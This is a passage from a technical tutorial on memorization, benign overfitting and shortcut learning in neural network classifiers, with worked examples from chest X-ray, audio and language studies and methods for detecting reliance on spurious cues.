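Computing the score as defined is rarely practical. A standard error of 0.1 for every example in a set of 50,000 would require about 100 models for each omitted example, or five million in all. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced this to a few thousand by training each model on a random 70% of the data. They estimated each example's score as the difference in accuracy on it between the models trained with it and those trained without it, so they could use the same models for every example. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 models, of which about 1,400 were trained with any given image and 600 without it. The standard error from the limited number of models is then at most about 0.024.

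The estimate describes models trained on 70% of the data. An unusual example has fewer similar examples to support it in this smaller set, so I expect its score to be somewhat higher than with the full set. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise, because a larger share would leave too few models that had not seen a given example. The scores were very consistent when they repeated the estimation, and were similar across network designs with similar accuracy.

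They also tried a faster method, which failed. Instead of training whole networks, they trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), kept its inner layers fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining. The inner layers had already learned from every image, including those left out when retraining the last layer, and had placed the unusual images near others of their class. Measuring memorization properly therefore requires leaving an example out of every stage of training, including any that only produces features.

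Cheaper methods avoid retraining by estimating its effect. The memorization score is an example's influence on the model's prediction for that same example, so any method that estimates the influence of training examples on predictions can also rank examples by their influence on themselves. A classical tool, the influence function, approximates what would happen if training gave one example slightly more weight. It works well for simple models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found it unreliable for deep networks and developed a replacement that works in several steps:

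1. Approximate the trained network by a model that is linear in its weights, so that the gradient of the network's output represents each example.
2. Shorten these very long gradients by random projection.
3. Apply a known formula for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that estimates how an output would change if one training example were missing.
4. Combine the results from a handful of trained networks.

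To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the data and checked how well the summed influence scores of the examples in each subset predicted the networks' outputs. TRAK did as well as methods that need thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. However, they did not evaluate it as a measure of memorization. It estimates changes in a network's output, which can be large without changing the predicted label. For diagnosis, it would be sensible to use TRAK to pick out candidate memorized examples and then confirm a sample by retraining without them.

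### Why a model may have to memorize

If memorizing only reproduced wrong labels, the best model would do none of it. Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* is that this is false for data with a long tail, meaning data in which rare kinds of example together make up a substantial share. Photographs of birds, for example, include many combinations of species, angle and setting, most of them uncommon. The argument runs as follows:

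1. The data are a mixture of many subpopulations, and a learner can't predict well on some of them until it has seen at least one example.
2. A training set of n examples from a long-tailed mixture will contain many singletons, meaning the only example from their subpopulation.
3. Some singletons come from subpopulations so rare that the model will almost never meet them again, and memorizing these gains nothing. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, and memorizing one of these improves accuracy on its whole subpopulation.
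4. One example isn't enough to tell which of the two a singleton is. A learner that refuses to memorize the useless ones will also miss the useful ones.

Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, so the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then singletons. Each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. A learner that fits none of them would therefore add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. The increase is about 7 points if there are ten equally common classes and a tenth of the learner's guesses are right. This is substantial, since the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

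The argument extends to wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely to be correct than any alternative, the learner does best to fit it, even though some of the labels it fits this way will be wrong. When a mislabeled example comes from a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, so fitting the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm. Feldman notes that noise rates in the usual benchmark datasets are low and that mislabeled examples there tend to be atypical, which would favor learners that memorize aggressively.

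#### Testing the argument on images

Feldman and Zhang tested these ideas on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. The memorized images therefore helped test accuracy more than random ones did, even though they included outliers and mislabeled pictures, but the 0.8-point difference is modest for a third of the dataset.

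The theory also predicts that individual memorized examples should help with particular new ones. So Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of one training image and one test image of the same class, in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. They found:

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
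|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

MNIST has little variety and many examples of each digit, so the theory predicts few such pairs there. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing the removed images had helped almost only on a small number of similar test images.

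Two things make the CIFAR-100 result look stronger than it is. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which is the leakage between training and test sets described earlier, though more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4. The researchers also chose the training images because they helped with these particular test images, and the same images would probably help less on a fresh test set. Still, most of the remaining pairs are visually similar, which is good evidence that the effect is real.

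*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested the theory on language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorization. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites its results as support for the theory, although Park and colleagues' findings suggest caution about measuring memorization with influence functions. The survey adds that memorizing may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare features can also help models handle new combinations of those features.

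#### Noise fitting and useful memorization

Noise fitting is memorizing a wrong label. It raises training accuracy, but it cannot make any new prediction correct and may worsen predictions on similar inputs. Memorizing a rare correct example also raises training accuracy, but it can make the model right about new examples like it. Fitting singletons can improve accuracy on new examples on average, as Feldman argues, but the gain comes entirely from the singletons with correct labels.

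The memorization score can't separate the two, as the Waterbirds table showed. Checking the label by hand can. So can measuring influence on held-out examples, since a training image that makes the model right about several correctly labeled new images is unlikely to be mislabeled. The absence of such an effect is weaker evidence, because the held-out set may simply contain nothing like a rare example. (Telling mislabeled examples from minority examples under a shortcut raises further difficulties, which a later section takes up.)

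### Benign overfitting

A model can sometimes fit its training set perfectly, noisy labels included, and still predict new examples almost as well as possible. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

The small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has 100 training examples instead of four, each with a feature of its own plus the shared feature that points to the true class, and 20 of the labels are reversed. Many sets of weights fit all 100 labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a linear model, starting from zero, ends at the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. In this example, that set has a weight of (80 − 20)/101, or about 0.59, on the shared feature. Each correctly labeled example's own feature gets 0.41, and each mislabeled example's own feature gets −1.59, enough to override the shared feature.

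The model reproduces all 20 wrong labels but still classifies new, correctly labeled examples with 100% accuracy. Each new example has its own feature, which the model has never seen and which has a weight of zero, so the output depends only on the shared feature. The wrong labels reduce that output to 0.59, but it is always in the right direction.

The scores in this example can also mislead if the held-out test comes from the same noisy source. In that case, 20% of the test labels are wrong too, so the model would score 80%. The generalization gap would be 20 points and the average memorization score 0.20, even though the model makes no real mistakes. Checking whether fitted noise does harm requires a test set with clean labels.

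The same example shows when overfitting stops being benign. It is benign only if the features used to fit wrong labels do not recur. If a new example shares the feature unique to a mislabeled training example, the output is 0.59 − 1.59 = −1, which is wrong. If the 20 exceptions were instead rare but correctly labeled examples, the weights would be the same, and the model would be right about new examples like them. Overfitting is not benign in a model that relies entirely on resemblance, such as a nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example. With 20% of training labels reversed at random, this rule fits the training set perfectly but is wrong on about 20% of new, correctly labeled examples.

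The shared signal must also outweigh the noise. As the share of reversed labels approaches 50%, the weight on the shared feature approaches zero, and any further disturbance can reverse the output. The model also needs more capacity than it takes to fit every label. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments, test error was worst when a network was just large enough to fit every label, and fell again as networks grew beyond that size, a pattern known as double descent. With stronger weight decay, the worst test error occurred in larger networks. For some network designs, accuracy stopped improving with size before it was perfect.

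Ordinary image classifiers don't fully meet these conditions. When Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, which shows that fitting the noise did harm. Feldman and Zhang point out that under the conditions where theories of benign overfitting prove that fitting noise need not hurt, a suitably regularized model that doesn't fit the noise does equally well. These theories therefore explain why perfect fitting can be harmless, but not why it would be an advantage, as the long-tail argument does.

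### What memorizing networks do with new inputs

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a convolutional network on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different initial weights. The copies agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images their accuracy stayed near chance, and they disagreed more as training went on, while each became more confident in its answers. If networks trained on random labels gave each new image the label of the most similar training image, the copies would tend to agree. Copies trained on true labels continued to agree on new images. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion, that networks "have one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

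Comparing several copies of a model that differ only in their random seed can help detect memorization without labels. If the copies often give different confident answers on held-out inputs, those answers probably rest on memorization. Agreement does not show that the model is sound, because the copies may share a shortcut. For example, copies that have all learned to rely on the background will also agree on held-out images.

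Attri and Guth also found that networks do not store random labels independently of one another. With larger training sets, networks needed fewer passes through the data to memorize it. Reaching 95% training accuracy on n examples took roughly a + b/n passes, where a was about 35 for random labels and b was about 75,000. By this formula, 3,125 images would take about 59 passes and 50,000 images about 36. The value of b was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels, so part of the effect may come from a fixed start-up phase spread over more images. Attri and Guth leave the cause open.

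A network that answers poorly on new inputs may still have learned something useful. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) trained networks on partly randomized labels and then built a simple classifier, called a probe, from the activity of each inner layer. They built the probes using only the corrupted labels, yet in all but one of their setups, a probe on at least one layer predicted true labels better than the network did. In the best case for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probe was more than twice as accurate as the network. They trained the networks without dropout or early stopping, so the probes were compared with weaker networks than a careful developer would produce.

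The separation was even clearer in Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks. The weights of each inner unit formed a wave pattern, and keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit gave nearly perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The networks had learned the rule, but the part of their weights that fitted the wrong answers hid it. This method relied on knowing what the solution to modular addition looks like. A more general method, which sorted whole units into those that generalize and those that memorize, recovered less.

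Data augmentation can produce useful features even when every label is random. Zhang and colleagues had left augmentation out of their random-label runs. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) added it, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels and many altered copies of each image. They then classified new images by comparing their inner-layer features with those of correctly labeled training images. This gave 76.2% accuracy, against 12.4% without augmentation and about 40% for an untrained network. The altered copies of an image all had the same label, so the network had to learn features that stay the same under cropping and recoloring, and these were also useful for recognizing objects.

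Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorization. Unlike in benign overfitting, the network's own predictions on new images were no better than chance. Its last layers had fitted the random labels, and using the features in the earlier layers required correct labels. When a model that has fitted noise scores badly on held-out data, its inner layers may or may not contain useful features. A probe trained on those layers with a small set of checked labels can show whether retraining the last layers might be enough or whether the whole network needs cleaner data.

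## Testing whether a model relies on a shortcut

A developer who suspects that a model uses a particular cue can check in four ways. The easiest is to sort the held-out examples by the cue and compare accuracy between the groups. Training a small model on the cue alone takes a little more work, changing the cue in the test inputs takes more still, and collecting data from a new source usually takes the most. It makes sense to go in that order, because the earlier results help in designing the later tests.

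These tests are most useful on a model that already does well. According to *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), weak classifiers, such as one that has to tell many dog breeds apart, often fail because they underfit or confuse similar classes, so attributing their errors to a cue means little. A model with high accuracy may still rely on a shortcut. The paper describes two networks that both did well on a task involving glasses but relied on different features, some of them spurious.

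### Accuracy by group

This test needs a record of the cue for each held-out example. Each combination of cue and label forms a group, as with the four groups in Waterbirds. A model that relies on the shortcut is much less accurate in the minority groups, where the cue and the label disagree. With three or more classes, it also helps to check which wrong answer the model gives. For example, a model that relies on negation words should mistake neutral sentence pairs for contradictions more often than for entailments.

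In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labeled as toxic or not toxic. Each comment is also tagged with any of eight demographic identities it mentions, so there are 16 groups of identity and label. BERT's accuracy averaged 92.6% over the whole test set but was 59.0% in its worst group. RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, had an accuracy of 55.7% in its worst group. These results suggest that the models treat the mention of an identity as evidence about toxicity.

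A low score on the worst group doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, for three reasons. First, the lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. If a model's true accuracy were 90% in each of 16 groups and each group had 100 test examples, the lowest measured score would still be near 85%. Second, models often do badly on a rare class whatever the cue, and toxic comments are much rarer than non-toxic ones. Comparing toxic comments that mention an identity with toxic comments that mention none would separate the effect of the cue from the effect of rarity. Third, the minority examples may be harder for some reason unrelated to the cue, and ruling that out takes a second model.

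The test also can't detect cues that nobody has recorded. Ravuru and Srivastava try to find such cues by having a language model propose surface patterns in the text, each written as a small program that returns true or false. They keep the patterns that are statistically associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. On CivilComments this produced ten patterns. Six of them together picked out six of the eight recorded identities, all but "male" and "female", without using the identity labels. The method can't find cues that are hard to express as a rule, such as a writer's style.

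### A baseline that sees only the cue

If the cue is something a developer can write down, such as the hospital an X-ray came from, they can train a very simple model on it alone and compare its score with the full model's. If the simple model scores nearly as well, the full model's held-out score is little evidence that it learned anything beyond the cue.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH). On new patients from the two hospitals combined, the network reached an AUC of 0.931. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

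After outside review, the researchers added a baseline that ignored the images and ranked each X-ray by the pneumonia rate at its hospital. This baseline reached an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia but about 20% of the X-rays without pneumonia.

Scoring each hospital separately is an easy way to check whether the network used the hospital, which this baseline doesn't show. The cue is constant within one hospital, so it can't help there. The network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals did about as well on their own patients, with AUCs of 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH. Training on both hospitals had greatly raised the combined score without making the network better at finding pneumonia within either. Zech and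 colleagues also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two.

Sometimes the suspected cue is anything outside the lungs, which can't be recorded in a table. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained and tested networks on chest X-rays with a box covering the lungs. The AUC for pneumonia was still at least 0.74. A classifier given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60, so the uncovered part of the image contained usable information beyond those facts.

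Some of that information could be legitimate, since an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs may be visible outside the covered area. To check this, the researchers asked a radiology resident to find diseases in a sample of images with the lungs removed. He found 2 of 35 cases, one of which was an enlarged heart. A human reader is a useful control, although a network could in principle use valid signs that the reader doesn't know.

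A baseline can mislead whether its score is high or low. A high score shows that a cue is available, but the model being tested may not use it, as Li's minimal model suggested. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from sentence pairs. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a particular label were ten times higher than without the pattern. Neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern.

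A low baseline score rules out only the cue that the baseline was given. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates in the two were 32.8% and 41.1%, respectively. A baseline given only the hospital would have missed this cue. The researchers later found the reason by looking at the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored images from one of them with black and white reversed.

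### Changing the cue in the test inputs

Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by slight differences in the color of its walls, which was surprising because rats have poor color vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the experimenters controlled for smell. To test a model in the same way, researchers keep the intended feature and change the suspected shortcut.

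Removing or randomizing the suspected cue measures how much accuracy the model loses without it, and setting the cue against the intended feature measures which of the two the model follows. Geirhos and colleagues describe such a conflict in a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks classify as an elephant. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines both approaches, using a patch that the training data associate with dogs. The test set includes dogs without the patch and ships with it. A model could pass one half and fail the other, for example by recognizing unpatched dogs but classifying a patched ship as a dog.

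#### A negative control

Any test for shortcut reliance can produce false alarms, so researchers should also run it on a case where it should find nothing, called a negative control. Ravuru and Srivastava planned a negative control for their test, which uses a language model to rewrite a text so that it loses a suspected pattern but keeps its meaning. A program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's predicted probability for the label associated with the pattern falls. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

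On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the test confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs. The control used two sets of reviews, where the patterns associated with positive or negative labels are mostly sentiment words. Those words are part of what the task measures, so replacing one with another expression of the same sentiment shouldn't affect a sound classifier. The procedure flagged none of the patterns common enough to test (5 in one set and 8 in the other), and the average change in probability was below 0.01 in both sets.

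This is good evidence that the rewriting itself doesn't disturb the classifier much, though it comes from one model and one training run. The finding on MultiNLI is also needed, because a test that never flagged anything would pass every negative control.

#### Harder examples

When a cue can't be edited out, many studies compare examples that happen to contain it with examples that don't, but the two sets can differ in difficulty. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, studied five kinds of sound, each paired with another sound that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings with the accompanying sound and another on recordings without it, then tested both classifiers on both kinds of recording.

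Each score below is the average of the classifier's recall on the target sound and its recall on everything else. Each cell gives the score for recordings with the cue, then the score for recordings without it. The last column is the first classifier's drop minus the second's.

| Target sound and cue | Classifier trained with the cue | Classifier trained without it | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
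| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 | 0.27 |
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 | 0.17 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 | 0.12 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 | 0.09 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 | 0.03 |

For liquids, the classifier trained without speech did equally well on recordings with and without speech, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the other classifier's drop. For birds, the classifier trained without wind also showed nearly half of the 0.18 drop, so the recordings without wind were probably harder. For applause, by contrast, the raw drop of 0.075 understates the effect.

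Bolaños and colleagues concluded that a classifier had learned a shortcut if its own drop was statistically significant, without subtracting the second classifier's drop. Every pair except dog and clock met this criterion. With about 50 test recordings per class, each score is uncertain by 0.04 to 0.08 either way, so the result for birds after subtraction could easily be due to chance. They called the dog and clock pair a negative control only after seeing that its drop was not significant. This null result is informative, but it is a weaker check than the sentiment test, where the researchers expected the outcome from the nature of the task.

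A tighter control is to train twin models that differ only in the cue. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) start two networks from the same weights and feed them the same images in the same order, except that a watermark or background nearly always matches the class in one network's images and is random in the other's. The difference between the networks' errors on the same clean test set measures the harm done by the cue. This method needs a training set in which the cue can be changed freely. For the CelebA portraits, Tsoy and Konstantinov had to swap some photographs for others, so the twins no longer saw the same people.

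#### When the edit is the problem

Editing an input can change more than the cue. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. When the researchers added one disease to X-rays that had shown none, existing diagnostic models also raised their predictions for other diseases. Even in the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers interpret this as shortcut learning, since diseases often occur together in the training data.

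Two radiologists checked 800 of the edited images and found that, for most diseases, 35% to 50% of the images showed an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. A model that predicted an enlarged heart in those images may have been right. Having experts read the edited images, as Cooke and colleagues did, is therefore a necessary control. Another control would be to run the editor without adding any disease and check whether the model's predictions still change.

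Covering part of an image has a similar drawback, because the result may be unlike anything in the training data. Sourget and colleagues' networks, trained on full X-rays, did better on images with the lungs removed than on images of the lungs alone. This may be because they relied on shortcuts outside the lungs, or because an X-ray without lungs looks more like a full X-ray than lungs on a black background do. A fairer comparison would cover an area of the same size in an unimportant part of the image.

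Removal can also miss a shortcut. In the hospital study, an average of 36 out of 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so erasing the metal token would have left the cue almost intact. Sourget and colleagues found a different problem with a network trained to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from photographs of the eye. The network did no better than chance when they covered the optic disc with a box, and an AUC of 0.78 was possible from the disc alone, as one would hope with a sound model. But when they slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images only, the AUC rose to 1.0. The network was sensitive to the size of the disc, which doctors don't accept as a sign of glaucoma by itself, so the shortcut was inside the region that was supposed to matter.

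### Data from a new source

Testing on data from a new source is the only one of these tests that can reveal a cue nobody suspected. It needs labeled examples from somewhere the cue's relation to the label is likely to differ, such as another hospital. When Zech and colleagues tested on X-rays from a third source, the Indiana University network, the AUC of the model trained on data from both hospitals fell from 0.931 to 0.815.

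The lower figure is close to the network's score within Mount Sinai and above its score within NIH. The combined score had been too high because it included the benefit of the hospital cue, and the network had not become worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. Whenever a score falls on new data, it is worth checking whether the fall comes more from a flaw in the old test than from the new one.

To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. Pneumonia was equally common overall in all five, at 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed. They tested each network on new patients from its own mixture and on the Indiana patients:

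| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained with equal rates scored lowest on the held-out test and highest in Indiana, and its two scores were practically the same. Because the cue was the only thing the researchers varied on purpose, this is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the fall in Indiana alone. The Indiana collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each score there is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way. This makes the ranking of the five networks in Indiana uncertain, but the gap of about 0.26 in the first row is too large to be due to chance.

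A model can score well on new data and still rely on a shortcut, if the shortcut also works on that data. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network meant to detect collapsed lungs could learn to detect the tube instead and do well at every hospital, yet miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Finding that shortcut requires scoring the network separately on patients with and without a tube.

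### Ruling out other causes of a drop

Scores often fall on new data even when there is no known shortcut, so a drop alone can't show what changed. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two collections of chest X-rays from the same institution. The collections partly overlapped in time, but the second ended eleven months later. The AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second. They investigated the difference by retraining or fine-tuning on the second collection, adding regularization, and redrawing the first collection's training set 200 times to check whether a lucky or unlucky split had produced the original score.

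If the new examples are simply harder, a model that never had access to the cue should also do worse on them. The audio classifiers trained without the accompanying sound and the network trained with equal pneumonia rates are two such models. The network's score was nearly unchanged on the Indiana X-rays, which suggests that they were not much harder to read.

Wrong labels in the new data lower the score of any model that does better than chance. If a fraction e of the labels in a two-class test is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy p will have a measured accuracy of p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With p at 90% and a tenth of the labels wrong, measured accuracy is 82%, though the model hasn't changed. Differences in labeling rules have the same effect. In the hospital study, people labeled the Indiana X-rays by hand from the radiologists' reports, while software labeled the others. The Mount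 Sinai software also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues point out that noisy training labels could even make a model look better on outside data, if that data was carefully selected and labeled.

To control for label errors, people should relabel a random sample from both test sets by the same rules, without seeing the model's answers. The sample should include examples the model got right, because checking only its apparent mistakes will find wrong labels that lowered its score but none that raised it.

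When the data may also differ in unrelated ways, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients, the test should change only the cue, as the five training sets did. Where that is impossible, one can train a model on images that hide the cue and test it on new images that hide it too. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on images showing only the lungs or only the optic disc, and these also did poorly on data from elsewhere. The glaucoma network trained on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78 on images of the disc and 0.53 on the outside collection. But the outside images were full eye photographs, so the unfamiliar background may have caused some of that loss. Covering the outside images in the same way would show how much of the loss remains.

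### An invented diagnosis

Suppose a developer trains a pneumonia detector on X-rays from two hospitals that contribute equal numbers of images. Pneumonia appears in 80% of the images from hospital A and 20% of those from hospital B. The model correctly classifies 99% of the training images and 87% of 2,000 held-out images. The 12-point gap looks like ordinary overfitting, and the obvious response would be stronger regularization.

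The developer first splits the held-out images by hospital. Accuracy is 87% at both. Splitting by diagnosis instead gives 87% for patients with pneumonia and 87% for those without. Only crossing the two reveals a problem. In the majority group, hospital and label agree, meaning pneumonia at A or no pneumonia at B:

| Group | Share of images | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Points of the gap |
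|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital and label agree | 80% | 99% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Hospital and label disagree | 20% | 99% | 55% | 8.8 |
| All images | 100% | 99% | 87% | 12.0 |

The minority images make up a fifth of the total but account for nearly three quarters of the gap. The model does little better on them than a coin flip. It doesn't rely entirely on the hospital, because a rule that used only the hospital would get every minority image wrong and score 80% overall.

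The developer can also estimate what the accuracy would be if pneumonia were equally common at both hospitals. Hospital and label would then agree for half of the images, whatever the shared rate. If accuracy within each group stayed the same, overall accuracy would be the average of 95% and 55%, which is 75%. The shift gap is therefore 12 points, on top of the generalization gap.

The minority group has 400 held-out images, so the standard error of its 55% accuracy is about 2.5 points. The true accuracy could reasonably be anywhere from 50% to 60%, but chance can't explain a 40-point difference from the majority group.

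Label noise explains only a few points of the difference in accuracy. The model misclassified 180 of the 400 images in the minority group, and a radiologist who re-reads those 180 finds that 18 had the wrong label. Counting all 18 as correct raises the accuracy from 55% to 59.5%, which is the most these corrections can add. The real improvement is smaller, because an image with a corrected label no longer belongs in the minority group. For example, if an image from hospital A was labeled "no pneumonia" but actually shows pneumonia, its hospital and corrected label now agree. Removing the 18 images leaves 220 correct answers out of 382, or 57.6%.

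The minority images might still be harder to read, perhaps because pneumonia patients at hospital B have milder cases. To check, the developer can discard majority images from the training set until half of each hospital's images show pneumonia, which leaves 40% of the data, and train again. A smaller training set will lower accuracy by itself, so the comparison should include a third model trained on a random 40% of the data. If the balanced model does about equally well on both groups and the random-subset model still shows the 40-point difference, the hospital cue caused the difference. If both models do much worse on the minority images, those images are harder to read, and balancing the training set won't fix that.

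## Why regularization, early stopping and validation accuracy do little against shortcuts

The three standard methods for narrowing a wide generalization gap usually fail to remove shortcuts. Penalizing large weights discourages complicated rules, early stopping prevents the network from fitting what it would learn late in training, and choosing the model with the best validation accuracy rejects rules that fail on new examples from the same source. But a shortcut is often simple and learned early, and by definition it holds on those new examples. Fitting the few examples that contradict it takes extra weights and training time, so a penalty or early stopping mostly keeps the network from learning those exceptions.

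The small linear model from the discussion of benign overfitting illustrates this. Suppose all 100 training labels are correct and the shared feature is a shortcut, so the 20 examples whose labels disagree with it are minority examples. Without a penalty, the model gives the shared feature a weight of 0.594 but still fits those 20 examples through the features unique to each. If training instead minimizes the squared error plus λ times the sum of squared weights, the shared weight becomes 60/(101 + λ), and the model gets all 20 minority examples wrong once λ exceeds about 1.7.

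At λ = 2, the shared weight has shrunk only to 0.583. Training accuracy has fallen from 100% to 80% while held-out accuracy has stayed at 80%, so the generalization gap has closed without the model improving. Early stopping has a similar effect, since the first update from zero weights moves the shared weight 60 times as far as any individual weight.

### Which features networks learn first

In Li's minimal model, a linear classifier followed the cue only if the cue predicted the label better than the intended feature did. Deeper networks can follow a cue that predicts the label less well. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated each example from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for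 the intended feature, and spread both across a 100-value input. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier, and counted a network as biased only to the extent that it relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did.

When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

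In a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks, a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and μ. Here μ is the distance from each class's average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations, so a more predictive feature has a larger μ. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time and twice as available as the intended feature, the intended feature would have to be right more than 98% of the time to dominate. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this figure is only a rough guide.

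The same preference appears in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the bird determined the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or dropping its color made it harder to use without changing its correlation with the label, and accuracy on those birds rose again.

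Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine the order of learning. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs made of many values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither value predicts the label alone, so a network has to combine them. The third value is a cue that usually equals the label, and the rest are random.

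When a spurious cue is correlated with labels set by an XOR rule, a two-layer network provably learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and the cue then suppresses learning of the rule. With a near-perfect cue, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group, where the cue matches the label, and zero on the minority group, where it doesn't. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue. Every training batch contains fresh examples, so the network cannot overfit a fixed training set, and a developer would see no generalization gap to close.

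The theorem requires the minority share to shrink toward zero as inputs grow longer. For a cue of constant strength, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR and keeps the cue as well. If so, stopping early would do harm, because the network would have learned only the cue by then.

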